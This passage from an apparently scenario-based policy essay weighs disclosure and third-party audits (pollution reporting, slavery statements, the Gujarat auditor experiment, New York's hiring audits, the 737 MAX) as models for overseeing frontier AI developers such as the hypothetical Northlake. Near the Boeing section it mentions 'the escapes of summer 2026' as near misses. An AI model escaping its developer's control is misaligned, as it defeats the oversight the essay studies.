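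It is much less clear how far pollution really fell. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and can choose among several methods. Graham and Miller cite a study of the waste that factories reported between 1991 and 1994, which found that half of the reductions were only changes in how factories accounted for their waste. For example, a factory could reclassify recycling as part of its production process and no longer have to report it.

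Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the factories' figures with readings from the government's air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match a fall in the chemicals measured in the air. They also examined the first digit of each reported number. In many natural sets of data, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is roughly

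$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, which suggests that factories were not reporting accurate estimates for those two chemicals. It does not prove fraud, because careless rounding could also disturb the pattern. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures later became more reliable.

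Self-reported data can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, sent a reporter to examine air in Portland that the register indicated was cancer-causing. The story did not hold up because the data was wrong, and nobody had corrected it even though it had been public all along.

Causes other than disclosure contributed to the real reductions. Graham and Miller found that three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the national fall in chemicals released into rivers and lakes. One had closed, another was producing less because demand had fallen, and the third had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency. Bui, an economist who studied oil refineries, concluded that disclosure may have helped reduce their reported releases but was not the only cause.

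Toxic releases are measured in pounds, which are a poor measure of danger, but there is no agreed unit at all for the risk that an AI model will help someone start an epidemic. The government could also check the factories without permission by placing a monitor outside the fence. Outsiders have no similar way to measure an unreleased AI model, so an independent check requires the developer's consent or a legal right of access.

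### Slavery statements in Britain

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. Of the older disclosure laws described here, it most resembles a law on AI safety frameworks, because companies mostly describe policies and intentions in their own words.

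A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. If it publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order it to comply, but the act sets no fine for a missing statement. An official review led by the politicians Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reported in 2019 that an estimated 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying, and that some others treated the statement as a "tick-box exercise". The government had not taken any company to court, and it had no list of the companies that had to report, which made it difficult to count the missing statements. It opened a central register in 2021, but using it was voluntary.

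Missing documents should be a smaller problem in frontier AI. There are only a few large developers, all well known, so journalists would notice a missing framework within days, and California can fine the company. The greater danger is that developers will publish frameworks with little substance. SB 53 requires more topics than the British act does, but a developer could cover many of them in careful wording that commits it to very little.

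### Why some disclosure worked better

| | Common measure | Readers who could act | Check on the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles grades | One letter grade | Diners, at the door | County inspectors gave the grade | Higher scores and more revenue for A restaurants; effect on illness disputed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Journalists, neighbours, regulators and legislators | Weak, since factories could estimate | Large reported reductions, some of them only on paper |
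| Modern Slavery Act | None | Campaigners and some investors and buyers | None required | Many statements missing or empty |

The cases differ in too many ways to show which column matters most. But a common measure seems risky if nobody verifies the reported figures, because companies know exactly which number to improve. According to Graham and Miller, factory managers favoured quick changes over new production processes because they wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters before the next edition.

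Safety frameworks resemble modern slavery statements more than restaurant hygiene grades. A state could bring them closer to the grades by requiring every large developer to run the same pathogen exercise and print the score on the first page of its system card. Readers could then compare Northlake's 60 percent with other developers' results. But developers could prepare for a known exercise, as chatbot companies in China can, so the disclosure law would also have to require an independent auditor to run the exercise and keep changing it.

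### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors in 1996. The auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sent a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and changed how those plants' auditors worked.

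| | Usual system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of them, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

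Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the usual system to check how honest the ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably charged too little to have taken all the readings.

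Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that figure by about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. When it found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. Plants only slightly above the limit faced this less than 10 percent of the time, so honest reports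 gave them little reason to clean up.

The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. Because they introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Two years may also be too short to show whether plants would eventually learn to bribe the colleges.

Gujarat's usual system already had seemingly strict safeguards. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Illinois and California have so far adopted similar protections but let developers choose and pay their auditors. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this arrangement is the part most worth changing.

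The experiment would be difficult to copy exactly for AI. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, while a state that assigned AI auditors at random might have only three competent ones to draw from. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar readings, but two teams that test the same AI model may get different results because one is better at prompting it. A bonus for agreement would also reward auditors for choosing easy tests that anyone could repeat. Repeat checks would work better for records, such as Northlake's monitoring logs, than for open-ended tests.

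Illinois would also need heavier penalties. If an honest report showed that Southmere had broken its framework, the company might pay the fine and carry on, much as the plants slightly above the limit did nothing.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited every year for racial and sex bias and to publish a summary of the results. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

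For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

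For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. An industry survey had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all of it. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so readers who had not saved a copy could no longer compare them. Some AI companies' safety documents have the same problem.

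The published audits look reassuring at first. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

Employers have a strong reason not to publish bad results. The law does not ban biased tools, but rejected applicants could use a low ratio as evidence under other discrimination laws. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose 20 more women applied to the same employer without stating their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. The women's true selection rate would be 40 in 120, and the ratio would fall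 from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for applicants whose sex or race was missing could push the ratios of many audited tools below 0.8.

The city did little to catch such problems. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped. Complaints from the public were unlikely to make up for this weak enforcement, because 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls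 to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Frontier developers should find the Illinois law harder to avoid, because a company with billions of dollars in sales cannot plausibly claim to fall below the law's revenue threshold. Developers also own their models, while most New York employers rent their hiring tools and cannot show an auditor how the tools work. But the Illinois law shares one weakness with the New York law, since neither sets a result that a company must achieve. The comptroller's review is also a warning to the state officials who will receive the Illinois reports, because an agency can read a faulty audit without noticing its faults.

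### The Boeing 737 MAX

A government licence can fail in the same way. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf, partly because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Those employees knew the aircraft far better than most officials did, but Boeing paid them and decided their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee.

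The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the officials assessing the aircraft did not learn of the change. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

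Northlake's memo could disappear in the same way if the state relied on Northlake's staff to decide what was worth reporting. The government's shortage of AI experts makes such delegation tempting. California's AB 1 would avoid the most obvious mistake by having the state assign the evaluators who work inside a company. Congress made a milder change to aircraft oversight in 2020, when it gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and limited what they could approve.

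Commercial flying has become very safe under this system, so the 737 MAX is a poor argument against certification itself. But aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. Investigators had wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second MAX crash. An engineered epidemic would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning how to improve AI licensing. AI regulators would have to learn from near misses instead, such as the escapes of summer 2026, but most current reporting rules don't cover near misses.

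Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, yet MCAS still changed after officials had formed their view of it. A frontier developer may change its model several times a year. An AI licence would need a rule on which changes require a new test, and the authority would need its own way of finding out about changes.

### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become "rituals of verification", which make people feel that someone is in control whether or not anything has improved. He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

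He argues that auditors cannot inspect everything a large organisation does, so they check its own system of controls instead. This gives the organisation a reason to build a system that is easy to audit, with written procedures, signatures and complete files. Sometimes the new system has little effect on the real work, but it can also displace that work as people spend their time on whatever the auditor can count. When a scandal reveals that an audit missed something, people usually demand more audits, so failure does little to discredit the method.

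Gujarat's usual audit system closely fits this description. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. The plants still bought the reports, and the regulator gave them little more than a formal review. Industry asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

The Illinois law could produce something similar, because its auditors will have to examine each developer's internal controls. An auditor could praise Northlake for appointing a respected safety chief, holding monthly meetings and keeping complete minutes, even if its trigger for outside testing stayed at nine in ten.

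Power's argument is harder to use as a guide to policy because it draws on examples rather than measurements and gives no reliable way to tell a ritual from a useful audit in advance. The Gujarat experiment also shows that a ritual can become a real check within two years, without replacing the auditors. A government would not avoid the problem by choosing disclosure instead. British companies published slavery statements that described no action, and American factories cut their reported pollution by reclassifying it. Frontier developers could do the same with safety frameworks. It would be even easier for them, because the harm the frameworks are meant to prevent may never occur, and a careless company could have the same record as a careful one for years.

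Auditors in Gujarat found it harder to keep inventing readings once they knew there was a one in five chance that an engineering college would soon measure the same chimney without warning. An AI law could use the same idea without first settling how much risk is acceptable or who should be able to block a model. The law would need to give a second team the right to choose some of a developer's past tests, read the original records and repeat what it could. The team would not tell the developer or the first auditor in advance which tests it would choose.
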